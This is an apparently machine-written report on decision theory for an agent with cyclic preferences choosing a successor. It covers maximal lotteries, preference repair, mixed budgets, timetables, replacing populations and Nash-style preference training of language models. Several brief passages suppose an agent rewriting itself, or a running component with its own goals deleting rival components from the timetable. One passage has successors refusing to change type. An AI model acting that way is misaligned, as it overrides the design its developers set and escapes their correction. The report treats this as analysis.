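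The range agent strictly prefers a coin toss between 0 and 10 to either action, because each action alone would miss the target, whereas the cyclic agent is only indifferent between its lottery and each possible result. The range agent also has a stronger reason to ignore the result of its toss. If the coin lands on 10 and the agent hasn't yet acted, another toss would bring the expected value back to 5. The agent would toss forever unless it could toss and act in a single step, or had modified itself beforehand to act on the result.

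### Repairing the preferences first

The agent could avoid these difficulties by making its preferences consistent and then choosing the best successor. A realistic agent with these consistent preferences would have no reason to change them back. But as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* acknowledges, showing that a cycle is wasteful doesn't settle which consistent preferences to adopt.

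niplav, a writer on the forum LessWrong, studies methods for making this decision. One treats preferences as arrows between options and looks for the ranking that requires the fewest changes to the arrows. niplav proves that the same rankings result from deleting the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, and then filling in the missing comparisons. For the three-way cycle, the method returns all three of the rankings abc, bca and cab, so the agent still has to choose among them.

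Another method, *Hodge decomposition*, uses the strengths. It splits them into a part that comes from a utility function and a part that goes round in cycles. The utility function is the one whose differences come closest to the stated strengths, as measured by the sum of squared errors. With three options and a strength for every pair, each option's utility is its average strength against all three, counting zero against itself:

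- u(a) = (1 − 2/3)/3 = 1/9
- u(b) = (−1 + 1/3)/3 = −2/9
- u(c) = (2/3 − 1/3)/3 = 1/9

The utility function accounts for preferences for a over b and c over b, each with strength 1/3, and a tie between a and c. The rest is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with strength 2/3. The repair discards that cycle, so the new agent would accept either a or c and never choose b, whereas the maximal lottery selects b a third of the time.

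| Method | Successor chosen |
|---|---|
| Fewest changed preferences | a, b or c, depending on the ranking adopted |
| Reversing the weakest preference | c |
| Hodge decomposition | a or c, which tie |
| Maximal lottery | a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 |

Repair is also sensitive to trivial variants of a program. If an exact copy of b is added to the menu, the repair with the fewest changes is to reverse the preference for c over a, because either of the other repairs would have to reverse two preferences, one for each copy. Every ranking the method returns therefore puts a first. Hodge decomposition also picks a, assigning it a utility of 1/3 and c a utility of 0. The copy of b thus decides the outcome even though neither method chooses b. Maximal lotteries avoid this because they satisfy cloning consistency.

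How much an agent needs repair depends partly on how many decisions it expects to make. Armstrong observes that an agent facing a single decision is under no pressure to maximize expected utility, while one facing trillions of related decisions is under a great deal. An agent that regularly reviews its own design is closer to the second case, so a lasting repair may be worth having even if the method is somewhat arbitrary.

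Repair also assumes that the cycle is a defect. niplav adopts expected utility as the standard for repair, but gives a 57% chance that a better theory could plausibly replace it. In *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, LaValle and Fishburn (1988) argue that intelligent people and groups can have good reasons for cyclic preferences in so many settings that a theory of rational choice should not exclude them. If the running example is one of those settings, the even cycle that Hodge decomposition discards is part of what the agent cares about, and the repaired successor stays in place only because it no longer cares about that part.

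## Shares, populations and mixed policies instead of a single draw

The trouble after a draw arises because the agent can run only one successor. An agent that could run a, b and c together, in the proportions 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, would not need to draw. Legislatures make this kind of compromise when they divide money.

### Shares of a budget

The hundred delegates in Brandl and Brandt's example are dividing a nation's tax revenue among four departments. Each of four parties has proposed a budget:

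| | A | B | C | D | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25.0% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30.0% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 18.3% |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10, so the maximal mixture is 1/6 A + 1/6 B + 2/3 C. The last column of the table shows the resulting budget. Education, for example, gets 40/6 + 30/6 + 40/3 = 25% of the money.

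The delegates can pass and spend this blend like any ordinary budget, and they never end up with A while a majority wants C instead.

The drawback is that the theory assumes delegates judge a blend as if it were a lottery. For example, 25 of the delegates rank the proposals ABCD, so they must be indifferent between C and an even blend of A and D. But compared with C, that blend moves a tenth of the budget from health to education and the military, and most delegates would have an opinion about that. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions leave out diminishing returns and departments that depend on or can substitute for one another.

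The theory also requires that no budget be obtainable as two different blends of proposals. Suppose someone put forward the even blend of A and D as a fifth proposal. The delegates would rank it like any other proposal, and their ranking might contradict the theory's existing result for the same budget treated as a mixture. With four departments, any fifth proposal breaks this requirement.

### A successor that takes turns

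A successor's time can be divided, just as money can. Let m be a successor that runs as a for 4 hours of each day, as b for 8 and as c for 12. Since m is a single program, it is itself an option that the agent can compare directly with a, b and c. If φ(m,x) is the time-weighted average of φ(a,x), φ(b,x) and φ(c,x), then m ties with all three, just as the maximal lottery does. It would then be a weak Condorcet winner, so the agent could build m and never afterward prefer a, b or c to it.

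But φ(m,x) may not be an average. Running as b in the morning might undo what a did overnight, or a few hours of each might be better than a whole day of any one. Even small effects like these determine whether the agent chooses m. If switching weakens m by 0.1 in every comparison, m loses to all three and the maximal lottery never selects it. If variety strengthens m by 0.1, m is a Condorcet winner and the agent chooses it with certainty.

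Averaging can fail even when the timetable has no side effects. Suppose the best successor on each criterion scores 1, the middle one 1/2 and the worst 0, and that m's score on each criterion is the time-weighted average. Then m scores 1/3 on speed, 7/12 on reliability and 7/12 on fidelity. It beats a on reliability and fidelity, c on speed and reliability, and b only on fidelity. With the usual weights, and margins doubled as before, the agent prefers m to a with strength 2/3, m to c with strength 1/3, and b to m with strength 1/3.

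So m has taken c's place in the cycle. The new maximal lottery assigns probability 1/6 to a, 1/3 to b and 1/2 to m, so an agent that designed m to avoid a draw still faces one. Changing the timetable wouldn't help, because the criteria score timetables the way the voting committee's members scored lotteries. Zeckhauser's argument therefore applies, and every timetable loses to some other timetable.

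The timetable would also have to be out of reach of whichever part was running. While m is running as a, it may have a's goals, and a realistic agent with those goals would delete b and c from the timetable if it could. Putting the timetable out of reach is another form of binding.

### A population that replaces its losers

A software agent can also run many copies at once. Brandl and Brandt describe a process that brings a population close to a maximal lottery without anyone computing the probabilities. In their version the members are balls in an urn, and a random voter compares two of them at a time. For successors, it works like this:

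1. Start with a large number of members, each of type a, b or c, in any mix.
2. In most rounds, pick two members at random and compare them. The loser changes to the winner's type.
3. In a small fraction r of rounds, pick one member instead and give it a random type.

If x beats y with probability (1 + φ(x,y))/2, then in the running example a always beats b, b beats c with probability 2/3, and c beats a with probability 5/6. Brandt simulated this case for 300,000 rounds, 2% of them random changes, starting with 3,000 members of type a. The population moved toward the maximal lottery, which corresponds to 500 members of type a, 1,000 of type b and 1,500 of type c. (The essay prints 2,500 for c, but c's share is half of 3,000, which is 1,500.) The random changes shift the balance point slightly, to about 505 of type a, 980 of type b and 1,515 of type c.

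To see why the population settles there, suppose the current mix is p. A comparison is between an x and a y with probability 2p(x)p(y). It then adds an x with probability (1 + φ(x,y))/2 and removes one with probability (1 − φ(x,y))/2, so the expected change in the number of x's is φ(x,y). Summed over all y, the expected change per comparison is 2p(x)φ(x,p). A type therefore spreads when the agent prefers it to the current mix. From equal thirds, a and c spread and b shrinks. At the maximal lottery every type ties with the mix, so none is expected to grow or shrink.

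Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, call this property stationarity. If we draw two candidates from a maximal lottery and a random voter picks one, the pick follows the same lottery. In the running example, the probability that a is drawn with another a and picked is 1/36. The probability that a is drawn with b and picked is 4/36, and with c it is 1/36. These add up to 1/6, a's share.

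Without random changes, the shares in a very large population would circle the maximal lottery and never approach it, and in any finite population all types but one would eventually die out. If random changes are too rare for the size of the population, the population consists of a single type most of the time. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the rate of random changes, r, is small enough, and the population is large enough for that r, the mix stays close to a maximal lottery in all but a small fraction of rounds.

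The preference that unsettled the agent after its draw now helps keep the population's shares steady. A member that changes from b to a makes the swap the agent wanted when it drew b, and such swaps cancel out across the population. Individual members keep changing type, however. At the maximal lottery, about 61% of comparisons change a member's type, so in a run as long as Brandt's each member changes about 60 times. This is harmless if the members do short, interchangeable jobs. If each has a long project of its own, it has the same problem as an agent that keeps redrawing its design.

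The members must also accept the verdicts. A b that judged by its own goals would refuse to become an a, and the mix would stop adjusting. A world that contains 500 a's, 1,000 b's and 1,500 c's is also a new option, much as m was. The three types might cooperate or interfere with one another, and φ doesn't account for this because it compares single successors.

### A single line of successors

Suppose an agent with one self at a time, like most in this report, regularly reviews its design. At each review, the current successor faces one challenger, which is equally likely to be either of the other two candidates. The challenger replaces the current successor with a probability equal to its chance of winning. The contests are the same as in the population, but the long-run shares are different.

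An agent that is b changes with probability (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3 at each review. An agent becomes b only from c, with probability 1/3, because b never beats a. In the long run, arrivals at b must balance departures, so the time spent as b is half the time spent as c. An agent that is a changes with probability 5/12, and an agent becomes a from b with probability 1/2 or from c with probability 1/12. By the same balance, the time spent as a is four-fifths of the time spent as c. The shares of a, b and c are therefore 8/23, 5/23 and 10/23.

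| Process | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Population with 2% random changes | 0.168 | 0.327 | 0.505 |
| Single line with random challengers | 0.348 | 0.217 | 0.435 |
| Winners of contests in a population fixed at equal thirds | 0.370 | 0.259 | 0.370 |

The difference is where the challengers come from. In the population, b meets c three times as often as it meets a, because there are three times as many c's. This helps b, which usually beats c and always loses to a. In the single line, b meets a and c equally often, however rarely a would survive in a population. The last row of the table has the same defect. Brandl and Brandt note that if nobody relabels the losing balls, the winners follow a different voting rule, based on how each option does against an average opponent.

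A single line would have the right shares if its challengers arrived in the proportions 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, because each type would then gain and lose equally often. But the agent would already have to know the maximal lottery to arrange this, whereas a population supplies the right challengers by itself. Drawing both contestants from a growing record of past winners is no substitute, because Brandl and Brandt report that neither the shares nor their average over time converges when a ball is added for each winner and none is removed for the loser.

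Rescaling the margins also changes the single line's shares, though it doesn't affect the maximal lottery. Suppose one criterion, drawn with probability proportional to its weight, decides each contest. The win probabilities then come from the margins before doubling, so a beats b with probability 3/4, b beats c with 7/12 and c beats a with 2/3. The population still approaches 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, but more slowly, while the single line's shares become about 0.36, 0.27 and 0.38. The long-run distribution of an agent that reviews itself one challenger at a time therefore reflects the procedure as much as the agent's preferences.

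### Language models that mix their answers

Developers have trained language models toward maximal lotteries over responses, and there the mixture causes much less trouble. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the objective. Let P(π,π′) be the probability that a random person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. Training looks for the π that makes

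min over π′ of P(π,π′)

as large as possible. With φ = 2P − 1, this is the symmetric game from the minimax argument, and the best possible guarantee is a win rate of 1/2.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups of users. Suppose 30% of users prefer response 2 to response 1, 35% prefer 1 to 3, and 35% prefer 3 to 2, and each group is otherwise indifferent. The equilibrium gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one score to each response and trains the model to maximize it. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model would always give response 1. If the group that prefers 2 to 1 became slightly larger than the other two, RLHF would switch entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium would move by a few percentage points.

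*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports a test on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 2,048 comparisons between red, green and blue. The comparisons were sampled from three people whose rankings form a cycle. A self-play method taught the model to name each color about 33% of the time. RLHF taught it to name one color every time, which in that run was green. Since the data gave green no advantage, the model must have settled on it through accidents of training.

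With open-ended prompts, training only approximates the equilibrium. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round of this method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all, and training makes the better-rated responses more likely. In runs from 2024, three rounds raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have inflated the gain. Even so, 45.3% is below the 50% that an unbeaten policy would reach against any rival.

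The method's theoretical convergence guarantee applies only to a random mixture of all the versions the model passes through during training. The practical method keeps one version, and Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover it. Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm so that, in the idealized case they analyze, the final version itself converges and the earlier ones don't need to be stored.

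An unbeaten policy also has some merit if the goal is to serve users well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the ratio of the best average utility any policy could give users to the average a trained policy gives them. Let β measure how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility. For large β, the worst-case ratio is about β/2 for Nash learning and at least about β for RLHF. No method that uses only one comparison from each user can improve on β/2.

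Often, though, the maximal lottery isn't a mixture. If 51% of users prefer one response and 49% another, it gives the first every time. Cai and Zheng (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* that this wastes extra samples. A user who can choose among ten answers gains nothing if all ten are the same, and a rival that always gives the other response still wins 49% of the time. They propose a game in which k + 1 players each submit a response and a random user picks a favorite. At a symmetric equilibrium, k samples from the equilibrium policy beat any rival at least k/(k + 1) of the time, or 90% with nine samples. The maximal lottery is the best choice for a single answer, but it mixes responses only where the majority's preferences require it.

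### Mixing answers and mixing goals

A model with a mixed policy is a single successor. Its weights don't change when it answers "red", and the next user may get "blue". The preferences in the game also belong to the users. Someone who wanted blue may be disappointed with red, but the model has no preference between colors that would lead it to rewrite itself. Munos and colleagues analyze a setting with one prompt and one response, in which no answer affects a later one.

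Goals guide many actions in a row. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two designs for a piece of software and draws afresh at each of ten steps. It will follow one design throughout only 1 time in 512, and will otherwise produce parts that may not fit together. It could instead treat each complete ten-step plan as a single response and draw one at the start. Each plan could then be coherent, but the agent would have to keep to the plan it drew while preferring another, as it did after drawing b.

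Developers can also mix goals deliberately. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models to represent different parts of a population. Each model yields a coherent policy, and a system can draw one to use. That avoids the jumble of half-finished designs, but the probabilities generally differ from those of the maximal lottery. They would differ if the reward models were the agent's three criteria, because the system would then be drawing a criterion by weight. The agent would object to that draw in advance, since it prefers c to the draw with strength 5/36.
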